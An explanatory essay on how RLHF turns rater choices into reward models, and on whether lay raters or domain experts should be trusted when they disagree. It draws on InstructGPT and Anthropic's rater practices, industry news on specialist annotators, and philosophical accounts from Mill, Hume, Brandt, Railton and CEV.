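# Whose judgments should count when human raters and domain experts disagree

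## How raters' judgments shape a model, and who the raters are

Companies that build chatbots and similar AI models train them in stages. In the first stage, a model learns to predict which words come next across a huge body of human writing. This makes the model fluent but also prone to reproduce whatever the writing contained, including bad advice. Developers therefore add later stages, including one in which they pay people to compare the model's answers and then adjust the model to produce more of what those people preferred. This is called preference learning, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

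Raters are the people who compare answers, and many papers call them annotators or labelers. A lay rater has no special knowledge of the answer's subject, while a domain expert has training or professional standing in it. Expertise depends on the question, so a cardiologist is an expert on blood pressure but a lay rater on contract law. Lay raters and experts often disagree about which of two answers is better, and the developer must then decide whose judgment the model should follow. The standard training method has a built-in policy for this, which applies even if the developer never considers the issue.

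### From a rater's choice to a trained model

A round of preference learning begins with a prompt that a user typed or might type. The model writes two answers and a rater picks the better one. Some projects ask raters to compare more answers at once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a model whose raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. The researchers split every ranking into pairs, so four answers gave six comparisons and nine gave 36. Developers like comparisons because, as Lambert points out in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves.

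When several raters judge the same pair, the developer combines their choices, for instance by majority vote. Often, though, only one rater judges a pair. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons were each judged by only one contractor, because second opinions cost money.

The developer then trains a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and estimates, as a single number, how much raters would like the answer. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Raters take no part in this step. InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts, and the reinforcement learning ran on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The raters' judgments, including their mistakes, therefore affect how the chatbot answers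 questions that no rater ever saw. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the pairs of answers that raters compared. Coyne (2026) observes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that almost every question about raters applies to those methods too.

To turn choices into scores, most developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r_A for the score of answer A and r_B for the score of answer B. Then:

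P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give A a 50% probability of being chosen. A gap of 1 in A's favour raises this to 73%, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If a share p of the choices go to A, the best-fitting gap is ln(p / (1 − p)). Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the gaps.

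The formula has a term for each answer but none for the rater, so standard training treats all raters as if they shared one scoring function and differed only by random error. If 62 choices in 100 go to A, every rater may have found the pair close to a toss-up, or a large group may have been sure of A and a smaller group just as sure of B. The fitted gap between the answers' scores is the same in both cases. Developers sometimes have information that could distinguish these cases but don't use it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a project at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, in which raters also marked how strongly they preferred the better answer. The team dropped the weakest preferences and gave all remaining comparisons equal weight.

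### An example: stopping the tablets

The following case and its numbers are invented. A user who takes tablets for high blood pressure has had normal readings recently and asks a chatbot whether to stop taking the tablets. Answer A warmly congratulates the user on the readings and says that stopping is probably fine. Answer B is drier. It says that the readings may be normal because the tablets are working, and that the user should not stop without talking to the prescriber.

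Suppose 75% of lay raters prefer A, and only 10% of doctors do. If lay raters supply 80% of the labels and doctors the other 20%, the pooled share for A is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.62. The learned gap is ln(0.62 / 0.38), or about 0.49 in A's favour. Other mixtures give other gaps:

| Doctors' share of the labels | Pooled share choosing A | Score gap, r_A − r_B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 1.10 |
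| 20% | 62% | 0.49 |
| 40% | 49% | −0.04 |
| 100% | 10% | −2.20 |

The sign flips when 0.75 × (1 − d) + 0.10 × d = 0.5, where d is the doctors' share, so d = 0.25 / 0.65, or about 38%. Below this share, reinforcement learning pushes the chatbot towards telling people that they can probably stop, although nine doctors in ten think the other answer is better. A real reward model fits thousands of prompts at once, so its gap for any one pair would not match these figures exactly. The developer could also flip the sign without hiring anyone, by counting each doctor's label two and a half times.

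A group's influence on a model depends on its share of the labels, which can differ a good deal from its share of the raters. Early in Anthropic's project, roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data.

A gap of 0.49 summarizes this pool accurately, but it predicts only that a rater drawn from the pool will choose A 62% of the time. Bai and colleagues attach the same condition to their reward model. Its scores matched how often crowdworkers preferred one answer to another, and the researchers expected the scores to hold for users to the extent that the crowdworkers resembled those users.

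In the tablets case, a single choice combines at least three judgments. The first is a medical one, about whether normal readings on treatment are a good reason to expect normal readings without it. Doctors know more about this than most people, and a lay rater can be wrong. The second is about which reply feels kinder. Patients are the ones affected by the tone, and doctors have no obvious advantage in judging it. The third is about how much risk the user accepts. Someone with bad side effects might sensibly accept a somewhat higher chance of a stroke to stop taking the tablets. A doctor can say how large that chance is, but how much it should weigh against the side effects is much more for the user to decide.

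The 75% of lay raters who chose A may include people who misread the medicine, people who liked the warmth and people who would take the gamble. Some of the doctors' preference for B may also come from professional caution rather than knowledge. A click doesn't record any of these reasons. Lambert lists more factors that a reward model compresses into one number, including honesty, length, taste, the rater's culture and the interface the rater used. Lambert also says developers use preferences when a question has no right answer, such as which of two poems is better. Part of the question about the tablets does have a right answer, and collecting preferences won't separate that part from the rest.

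Developers can ask raters to judge different aspects of a response separately. When testing InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had raters tick boxes for invented facts and harmful advice, and also score overall quality. But they trained the reward model on overall rankings.

### Measures of agreement

Researchers check rater pools mostly by measuring inter-rater agreement, commonly with one of four measures. Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same judgment. It can overstate how consistent raters are, because two people who choose between two answers by tossing coins will agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement between two raters. It equals (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means the raters agree no more than they would by chance, and 1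 means they agree perfectly.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with more than two raters and with missing ratings, and on a graded scale it can give small disagreements less weight than large ones. The intraclass correlation suits numerical scores, such as marks from 1 to 7. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters and random error.

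All four depend heavily on which raters are compared. In the tablets case, two randomly chosen lay raters agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²) and two doctors agree 82% of the time. A lay rater and a doctor agree only 30% of the time, well below the 50% expected if both chose at random. A developer who measured agreement only among lay raters would see an unremarkable figure and would not learn from it that doctors would mostly choose the other answer.

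### How two projects chose raters in 2022

InstructGPT's raters were about 40 contractors whom OpenAI hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. To screen candidates, OpenAI's researchers compared the candidates' rankings, and the passages they flagged as sensitive, with labels the researchers had made themselves. Labels used as the standard for checking raters are called gold labels. The researchers set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on the rankings and the flags. They also graded the candidates' own answers to delicate prompts, and asked which topics and cultural groups the candidates felt able to judge. The screening did not test knowledge of medicine or law, though the researchers generally told raters to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge.

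Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model follows the preferences of the contractors and also those of the researchers, who wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. While collecting training data, the researchers told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but they reversed the order for the final evaluations. In those evaluations, raters could still favour a much more helpful answer that was slightly less truthful, except in high-stakes areas such as medical advice. The same contractor might have picked answer A under the training rules and answer B under the evaluation rules. But the later rules help only a rater who can tell which answer is true, and a rater who believes that normal readings mean a cure would still pick A.

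Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to test a training technique, and they largely let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Upwork and selected them by spot-checking their writing, guessing that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations with the model would also judge its answers well. They did not filter workers by whether their judgments agreed with anyone else's. They hoped that data from a varied crowd would be as useful as a smaller dataset with heavier checking.

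The researchers told the crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. The reward models had a similar weakness. In one test pair about American presidential elections, they strongly preferred a polished explanation with errors, such as the wrong number of electors, to an answer that admitted ignorance. The researchers had written both answers by hand, and the reward models had trained only on model-written text, so the case is weak evidence about everyday use. Still, one would expect this kind of error when raters judge how an answer reads and seldom check it.

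Coyne uses the two projects as examples of different roles for raters, who may stand in for the developers, provide independent evidence, or have some authority of their own.

InstructGPT's screened raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate group from the same vendors, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, those figures correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.55. The screening selected people who agreed with the researchers and handled sensitive text well, but evidently it did not make them more consistent with one another. At Anthropic, researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time on some 320 comparisons, a kappa of roughly 0.26 on the same assumption. Bai and colleagues call this poor but suspect the sample was unlucky. The two projects can't be fairly ranked on these numbers, because InstructGPT's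 figures compare raters with each other and Anthropic's compares raters with researchers, on different prompts and answers.

OpenAI's researchers also tested whether reward models trained on some raters' preferences could predict those of other raters. They split the raters into five groups, trained the models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models were 69.6% accurate on the left-out group, compared with 72.4% on the groups they were trained on. The small drop suggests that contractors can be replaced with similar ones without much effect, but it is not evidence about replacing them with doctors.

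### The move towards specialists in 2025 and 2026

Since then developers have spent heavily on subject knowledge. For example, Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* reports that on 12 September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, emailed layoff notices to at least 500 people on its data annotation team, its largest team. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) quotes the notice, which said that xAI no longer needed "most generalist AI tutor positions". Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025) reports that the company, when asked for comment, pointed to a public post about its plan to make the specialist team ten times larger. The post listed finance and medicine among the fields.

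The following March, xAI was advertising for bankers, portfolio managers and credit analysts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026). But by June the company had paused hiring specialists, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). The team still had hundreds of experts a few days later, when Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reported a change of manager.

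Most of xAI's rivals rely on contractors from outside firms. One of the largest is Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. The company places doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI developers, and recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). But not everyone in this market is a senior practitioner, and bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and people with new advanced degrees who cannot find other work. A degree in a subject is some evidence of good judgment in it, and developers buying labels by the thousand may have little other evidence of a rater's judgment.

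The work has changed along with the workers. A Chinese-language feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), describes two jobs a former journalist did for Mercor. In the first, hundreds of people wrote sample questions and ideal answers, then listed in detail what made each answer ideal. In the second, the journalist graded real conversations on how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable.

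Written criteria like these could separate some of the judgments that the tablets case mixes together. A doctor could write "tells the user not to stop before speaking to the prescriber" as one criterion, and patients could judge the tone under another. If the developer instead asks the doctor which answer is better overall, the doctor's views on what tone is kind and what risk is acceptable shape the reward model along with their medical knowledge.

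## Mill's argument that those who know both options should judge

When the choice between two answers depends on tone or on how much risk to accept, a developer needs some way to decide whose judgment should count. John Stuart Mill proposed a rule for such questions in *Utilitarianism* (1861), a short defence of the theory that actions are right in proportion to how much they promote happiness. His rule is that people who have had both of two things should judge which is better to have. Mill was writing about pleasures, but the rule extends easily to other choices.

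### The test

Mill took happiness to mean pleasure and the absence of pain. Critics had called this a doctrine fit for swine, since a pig can have plenty of pleasure. Jeremy Bentham, the leading utilitarian of the previous generation, had compared pleasures by quantity, chiefly their intensity and duration. Mill added quality, so he had to explain how anyone could tell which of two pleasures is of higher quality.

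In chapter 2 of *Utilitarianism*, Mill argues that one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all the people who have experienced both decidedly prefer it, whether or not they feel a moral obligation to. If they would keep it even though it brings more discontent, and would not trade it for any amount of the other that they are capable of enjoying, Mill says its quality matters so much that quantity hardly counts. If these people disagree, the majority's judgment is final.

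Mill thinks a competent judge must be equally acquainted with both pleasures, equally able to enjoy both, and in the habit of self-observation. Crisp (1997), in the *Routledge Philosophy Guidebook to Mill on Utilitarianism*, adds that the judge must have enjoyed each pleasure for the right reasons. A reader who likes Hegel only because the book reminds them of a beautiful lecturer can't say much about the pleasure of reading philosophy.

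Mill also asks for a "decided preference", which differs from a choice. Saunders (2010), in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, points out that someone who loves poetry may still turn to push-pin, a children's game, when tired of verse. If every choice showed which was better, poetry would be better than push-pin one evening and worse the next. A rater's click is a choice made at one moment, often quickly, so it falls some way short of the considered judgment Mill had in mind.

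The verdict settles only which pleasure is more worth having, "apart from its moral attributes and from its consequences". People who have drunk both whisky and water can say which is nicer, but that experience doesn't qualify them to judge what whisky does to the liver.

Mill's main argument for the test is that there is nobody else to ask. Even someone who cares only about quantity must find out which of two pains is sharper, and only people who have felt both can say. Mill thinks the same holds for whether a particular pleasure is worth a particular pain. A patient faces a similar question when a treatment works but has unpleasant side effects.

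### Hume's true judges

David Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* addressed a similar question about art a century earlier. Hume's "true judges" need good sense, delicacy (an ability to notice small qualities), practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice, and their joint verdict is the standard of taste. Mill's judges mainly need experience and the capacity to enjoy, rather than the trained skill Hume requires.

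To explain delicacy, Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a barrel of wine. One says it is good apart from a hint of leather, and the other says it is good apart from a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them, but when the barrel is emptied, there is an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. The key serves as a gold label because it shows who was right without anyone having to trust the tasters. Hume thought that established rules of art could do something similar for poetry, but few disputes about taste can be settled this clearly.

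Hume also accepted that good judges can differ without either being at fault. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and there is no standard for deciding which preference is right. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) argues that the judges' joint verdict sets the standard because it includes these blameless differences, not because the judges agree.

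### Does the verdict reveal the better option or make it better?

Mill's text allows two readings. On the evidence reading, one pleasure is better than another regardless of what anyone thinks, and competent judges are good at recognizing which. On the constitution reading, the preference of competent judges is what makes one pleasure better than another.

Some of Mill's wording suggests the constitution reading, since he introduces the test to explain what he means by a difference in quality and what makes one pleasure more valuable. Most of the commentary discussed here argues against it. Crisp notes that Mill treats judgments of quality like judgments of intensity, and nobody supposes that a pain is sharp because a judge called it sharp. Gibbs (1986), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures*, objects that if the consensus created the difference, each judge would need to know the consensus before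 forming a view, like a voter who had to learn the election result before deciding how to vote.

David Brink's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, compares the issue with Socrates' question to Euthyphro about whether the gods love pious things because they are pious, or things are pious because the gods love them. Mill explains the judges' preference by their sense of dignity, which Brink takes to mean that the judges respond to a value a life already has. But *Mill's Metaethical Non-cognitivism* (2017) finds serious difficulties in both readings and proposes a third, "psychological" one.

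The readings give different advice only when the judges disagree. Suppose that 100 competent judges compare two options and 60 prefer the first. On the constitution reading, this majority makes the first option better, and there is nothing more to investigate unless some of the judges turn out not to be competent. An even split would mean that neither option was better.

On the evidence reading, the 40 might be right. Following the majority is still sensible, as Crisp says, because the majority is more likely to be right than the minority. Saunders cites Condorcet's jury theorem in support, which holds that a majority is more reliable than a single judge if each judge is right more often than not and errs independently. With three judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time. But the gain shrinks if the judges make the same mistakes for the same reasons.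 A developer who accepts the evidence reading should therefore want to know why the 40 disagreed and whether the 60 share some source of error. An even split would mean the developer did not yet know the answer.

A developer can use different readings for different questions. The constitution reading is plausible for whether a message to a patient is kind, because that depends largely on how patients receive it, but it can't be right for whether a drug prevents strokes.

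### Experienced people who choose the lower pleasure

Mill gives two explanations for why people who could enjoy a higher pleasure, such as reading a good book, often choose a lower one, such as watching something undemanding. The first is weakness. People often take the nearer good while knowing that it is worth less, as when they damage their health through indulgence. The second is that people who settle into lower pleasures for good have usually, Mill believes, lost the capacity for higher ones before they choose, so they are no longer competent judges. He compares this capacity to a "very tender plant" and says that it dies if a person's work and company don't exercise it.

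Mill seems able to dismiss any judge who gives the wrong answer. *Mill's Hedonism* (2019), a set of notes from a Pomona College ethics course, reports a student's suspicion that Mill is cheating, because his test can only produce the result he already believes. The lecturer thought Mill had a defence but that the case would be close.

The charge succeeds if a preference for the lower pleasure is the only sign of a lost capacity. No preference could then count against Mill, and unanimity among the remaining judges would not support him. But if there are other signs, his reply is a factual claim that could be false. Mill names causes that a researcher can look for, such as a lack of time and opportunity. A researcher could also find people who have read poetry all their lives, can still explain what is good in a poem and plainly enjoy it, and ask them which pleasure they would rather give up.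 Hume similarly held, in discussing true judges, that whether a person has good sense and a delicate imagination is one of the "questions of fact, not of sentiment", which people must settle by argument and evidence like any other.

So Mill's test need not be circular, though he did little to show that it would favor the higher pleasures. He simply called it an "unquestionable fact" that people equally acquainted with both kinds of pleasure prefer a life that uses their higher faculties.

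Developers can make the same circular argument. Because OpenAI screened InstructGPT's contractors for agreement with its researchers, any later agreement between the two groups is weak evidence that the researchers were right.

Saunders argues that Mill lets quality and quantity trade off, which makes the lost-capacity reply less necessary. A drinker may prefer a glass of excellent wine to a bottle of poor wine, but a bottle of decent wine to a thimbleful of something slightly better. Many commentators instead take Mill to hold that any amount of a higher pleasure beats any amount of a lower one, so that a competent judge who picks the lower pleasure is always a problem for Mill. But Mill says only what would follow *if* judges refused to trade one pleasure for any amount of another, and never says that all differences in quality are so large. He also describes the judges' preference as the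 rule for measuring quality against quantity, which would have little use if quality always won.

Beaumont (2021), in *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence*, defends a more demanding interpretation of the passage but answers the same difficulty by having the judges compare whole ways of life. Most people would give up a little reading to have dessert as well, which seems to count against Mill if reading is the higher pleasure. The problem largely disappears when the judges compare whole lives, because a life that includes reading can include dessert too, and someone living it may reasonably refuse to swap it for a life with any amount of dessert and no ability to read.

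If Saunders is right, a judge can choose the lower pleasure on a given evening without being weak or damaged, so Mill has fewer choices to explain away. On this view, however, the test no longer gives a permanent ranking of whole kinds of pleasure. It compares particular amounts of particular things, which is much closer to what raters do.

### Upbringing and dulled tastes

If the capacity for higher pleasures survives only in people whose work and company favour it, the competent judges of Mill's day were mostly people with schooling and leisure. Their agreement might show that poetry is better than push-pin, or only that they had similar upbringings. Mill excludes preferences that come from moral obligation, but not those that come from pride, which he lists as a possible explanation of the judges' preference.

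Crisp replies to the charge of elitism that an unwelcome view may still be true. He adds that Mill did not want to force anyone to read philosophy, since people who don't enjoy it gain nothing from it. Mill blamed bad education and bad social arrangements, and saw no natural reason why everyone born in a civilized country should not have the mental culture a good life needs. These replies answer the charge that Mill held ordinary people in contempt, but they do less to address bias. Judges with the same schooling may share the same errors, so if their preferences are treated as evidence, a large majority is weaker evidence than it seems. Judges also cannot establish that they are unbiased just by saying so. Hume required judges to be free from prejudice, yet in the same essay he dismissed the Quran as a "wild and absurd performance".

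Acquiring one taste can also spoil another. Crisp and Gibbs both quote Alan Ryan's claim that a half-hearted sensualist with a taste for philosophy cannot judge the attractions of debauchery, just as a sensualist flicking through Hume cannot judge the pleasures of philosophy. Crisp grants that this is true of some people but knows many philosophers who keenly enjoy physical pleasures. Still, few people are likely to be equally acquainted with two very different pleasures, and those who are may not prefer either one. Gibbs gives the example of a keen theatregoer who is also a keen athlete and likes both very much.

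The same dulling could affect expert raters. A doctor who has read clinical prose for twenty years may no longer notice how cold it sounds, and may be bored by the slow explanation that a newly diagnosed patient needs.

Gibbs also replies to Ryan that people can assess a way of life without having lived it. Karl Marx could see that factory workers in nineteenth-century England were miserable without becoming one himself. People need only know the elements of a life and learn from those who lead it. This is sensible, but it weakens the claim that only first-hand experience qualifies someone to judge, and it allows some specialists who lack that experience to count as judges again.

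### A patient and a specialist as raters

A developer who applied Mill's test when choosing raters would give no weight to a degree or a licence in itself. A medical licence is good evidence that a doctor knows how treatments work and what usually follows from them, but not that the doctor has undergone any of them. A lay rater can therefore be a competent judge of a medical experience when a domain expert is not.

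Suppose a user with failing kidneys asks a chatbot to help choose between two kinds of dialysis, a treatment that does part of the kidneys' work of cleaning the blood. With haemodialysis in hospital, a machine filters the blood, typically for about four hours three times a week. With peritoneal dialysis, patients run fluid into and out of the abdomen at home, often every night while they sleep. Answer A recommends the hospital, because nurses do the work and the patient has whole days off from treatment. Answer B recommends home, because the patient's days stay free and there is no exhausting session to recover from.

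A kidney specialist knows far more than most patients about survival, infection and who cannot safely use one of the treatments. Mill would class these as consequences, which his test does not cover. The test applies to what each treatment is like from day to day, including whether the exhaustion of one is worse than the nightly routine of the other. Patients who have had both treatments may be qualified to judge these points when the specialist is not.

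The specialist's view still has some value. Gibbs thinks Mill might allow the medical profession an opinion on how much cancer hurts, and a specialist who has listened to hundreds of patients who changed treatments may know better than any one of them how patients usually compare the two treatments. But that knowledge comes from the patients, so a developer who can reach them needs the specialist less.

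Patients who have had both treatments are not automatically good judges. Some will have switched because the first treatment stopped working or gave them infections, so they will remember it at its worst. Others will have been sicker by the time they started the second. The developer would come closer to Mill's equal acquaintance by looking for patients who switched in each direction and for different reasons.

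Suppose that 70% of these patients, mostly people with jobs, prefer home treatment, while the other 30%, who mostly live alone and like the company, prefer the hospital. This looks like one of Hume's blameless differences. Standard training would score answer B higher by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, and would push the chatbot towards recommending home treatment to everyone who asks. An answer that explained the difference and asked about the user's work and home life would probably serve both groups better, but the patients can't choose such an answer unless they are shown one.

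Experience helps much less in the earlier case of the blood-pressure tablets. High blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so someone who has been both on and off the tablets can compare life with and without the side effects but has learned almost nothing about the risk of a stroke. Worse, a rater who stopped and was lucky enough to stay well may feel sure that stopping is safe.

Rating tasks therefore differ in whether anyone can be a competent judge at all:

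| What the rater must decide | Who has known both alternatives | Who has only more information |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two poems is better | Readers who have read both and enjoy poetry | Scholars, on sources and technique |
| Which reply is kinder to a frightened patient | People who have been in that position and have read both replies | Doctors and nurses who have watched patients react |
| Which kind of dialysis is easier to live with | Patients who have had both | Kidney specialists |
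| Whether a lower risk of stroke is worth the tablets' side effects | Very few: people who have had the side effects and also a stroke | Doctors, on the size of the risk |
| Whether stopping the tablets raises the risk of stroke | Nobody | Doctors and medical researchers |
| Whether a contract clause would hold up in court | Nobody | Lawyers |

Mill's test is easiest to apply to poems, because a rater can experience both by reading them. A rater with some feeling for poetry can qualify within minutes, and a literature degree matters only so far as practice has sharpened that feeling, as Hume believed it could. Reading two pieces of advice, however, doesn't give a rater the experience of following either. The last two questions in the table are about what will happen or what the law is, so there are no two experiences to compare, and a developer should choose judges for their knowledge instead.

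Some choices that greatly affect how a life feels have no competent judges, because nobody can live out both options. A parent of sixty remembers life before children but cannot report on being childless at sixty. Applying Mill's idea to such choices requires imagining a judge who knows both futures. Philosophers do roughly this when they define a person's good by informed desire, meaning what the person would want if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well.

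## What people would want if they were informed

The simplest account of how a person's good depends on their desires, that people benefit when they get what they want, fails when a want rests on a false belief. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi describes a man named Ron who has a bad case of pneumonia. Ron wants drug B because he thinks it is the best treatment, but the best drug is A, and B does nothing against his kind of pneumonia, so a doctor who gave him B would satisfy his desire without treating his illness.

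People can also lack a desire for something they would enjoy. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no desire to. Eating some would benefit them, even though it would satisfy no desire they now have.

On the informed-desire account, what is good for a person is what they would want if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. As on the constitution reading of Mill's test, these desires make a thing good for the person and are not just evidence that it is.

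On the informed-desire account, a person's good depends on what that person would want if informed, whereas Mill's test relies on the judgment of other people who have known both options. Different things can therefore be good for two people who know all the same facts.

### Versions from Sidgwick to Railton

The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick considered an early version in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), on which a person's future good is what they would desire now if they accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to them. Sobel quotes Sidgwick's requirement of a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual". The emotional part matters because people can know that something will happen without knowing how it would feel. A smoker, for example, may know the figures on lung disease and still have no idea what it is like to be breathless on the stairs.

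Richard Brandt made the imagined correction more of a procedure in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable moment, a process Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy. Desires that would survive this process are rational, and those that would disappear are irrational. Only the facts may change the desire, so Brandt excluded anyone's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced moods. If a patient changes their mind on learning of a risk, their earlier desire was irrational, but giving in because a consultant looked disappointed doesn't show this.

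Under Brandt's test, a desire that no fact can shift counts as rational, so even someone who eats compulsively while fully aware of the danger has a rational desire to eat. Brandt accepted this result, but Sennett thinks compulsive eating is a textbook case of irrationality and that the theory should not classify it otherwise.

Harsanyi defines informed preferences as those a person would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it, and he calls actual preferences that conflict with them mistaken. He also requires a preference to be genuine, which rules out a compulsion to wash one's hands dozens of times a day and a fashionable taste that someone has talked themselves into. These verdicts are more plausible than Brandt's, but reaching them takes more than information, because someone also has to decide which desires are genuine.

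For drug users, Harsanyi leaves that decision largely to the person concerned. If an addict decides after careful thought to give up the drug and seeks medical help, that is their real preference, even if they keep giving in. Harsanyi expects most dying patients to want their painkillers even at the risk of addiction. But he repeats the philosopher James Griffin's story about Sigmund Freud, who refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he would rather suffer than be unable to think clearly, a preference that a doctor could not have learned from knowledge of the drugs alone.

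Griffin's own version, in *Well-Being* (1986), requires a desire to be formed with an appreciation of the nature of its object. This excludes more bad desires than requiring only knowledge of the facts, but it makes an account based on desire harder to defend. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wellbeing welfare utility and quality of life* points out that such a strong requirement makes the desire itself much less important and its object much more so. If everyone who properly appreciated friendship would want it, the natural explanation is that friendship is worth having. Someone who knew which things were worth having could then judge what is good for people without asking what they want, which is a far more ambitious kind of expertise than knowing about drugs.

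An informed version of a person can also have different needs from the actual person. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson give the example of someone who wants to see a film. It would help this person to look up when the film starts, but a fully informed version of them would already know and wouldn't want to look it up.

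Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, solves this by separating the two selves. A is the actual person, and A+ is the same person with complete and vivid knowledge of themselves and their surroundings, who reasons faultlessly about how to reach their goals. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to seek if A+ were about to be in A's position. A+'s wishes for their own life as A+ don't matter. Philosophers call A+ an ideal advisor.

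Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but cannot tell from how he feels, and milk would make it worse. Lonnie-Plus, the informed version of Lonnie, knows what is wrong. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids, and what would happen if Lonnie went without them. Weighing all this, he would want Lonnie to drink them. A doctor who had never met Lonnie would know about dehydration but not about his tastes.

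Railton expects people to have similar interests so far as they and their circumstances are similar. Nearly all dehydrated travellers need fluids, so a doctor would hardly need to know about a particular traveller to recommend them. Advice on whether to settle abroad would depend much more on who was asking.

### Informed preferences in AI alignment

The same idea appears in work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the right goals. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes several things an AI system might follow, including what a person tells it to do, what the person means, what their behaviour shows they prefer, and what they would want if they were rational and informed. Gabriel also lists people's interests and moral values as possible targets. An informed preference can still be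 for something that harms the person or somebody else.

Preference learning fits a model to the preferences raters express by clicking, so it fits the model to informed preferences only where the raters already know what matters.

The most ambitious proposal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward in 2004 as a goal for an AI far more intelligent than people. Arbital's entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes an AI that would do what existing people would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it could and consider all the arguments, knew themselves perfectly and had better self-control. The AI would act on these extrapolated wishes only to the extent that most people's agreed. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, but people might never agree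 on the best pizza topping.

In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky describes how such a correction might work. Suppose a person is about to drink a glass of bleach that they think is water. An AI with an accurate model of this person would predict that they will drink it. If the AI could separate the person's values from their beliefs, it could replace the model's belief about the glass with its own and run the decision again. In the corrected model, the person would refuse the bleach, because they value water. Yudkowsky warns that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy, so extracting coherent advice from it would take more than swapping in better beliefs.

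Muehlhauser and Williamson note that CEV has a different purpose from the philosophers' accounts. A philosopher's definition of a person's good must give a clear and plausible answer in every case, whereas CEV is a method for finding out what people value and only has to be accurate enough. A developer choosing raters also needs only a method that is accurate enough, so some objections that would defeat a definition don't rule out the method.

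### Whether there is one informed desire to find

J. David Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objects that there is no neutral way to present facts. Brandt wanted people to picture the facts in an ideally vivid way, but the same facts may move a person differently when presented in words, figures or pictures. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90 of every 100 people survive an operation or that ten die. If the patient would consent after hearing the first version but refuse after hearing the second, the facts alone do not determine what the informed patient wants.

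One reply is to count only the preferences that stay the same under every fair presentation of the facts. The account then works in many cases, including Ron's, since no honest description of drug B would make him want it. But some patients will have no stable preference about the operation, so the account gives no answer for them. The same problem arises when a developer briefs lay raters before they judge, because the expert who writes the briefing can influence the result by choosing the wording, even if every sentence is true.

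Sobel raised a different difficulty in a 1994 article. To compare all the lives open to them, a person would have to know what each would be like to live, and no one can know all of that from a single point of view. Sobel illustrates this with first kisses. Someone who has kissed several people can no longer find out what a different first kiss would have been like, because that experience depends on not having kissed anyone before.
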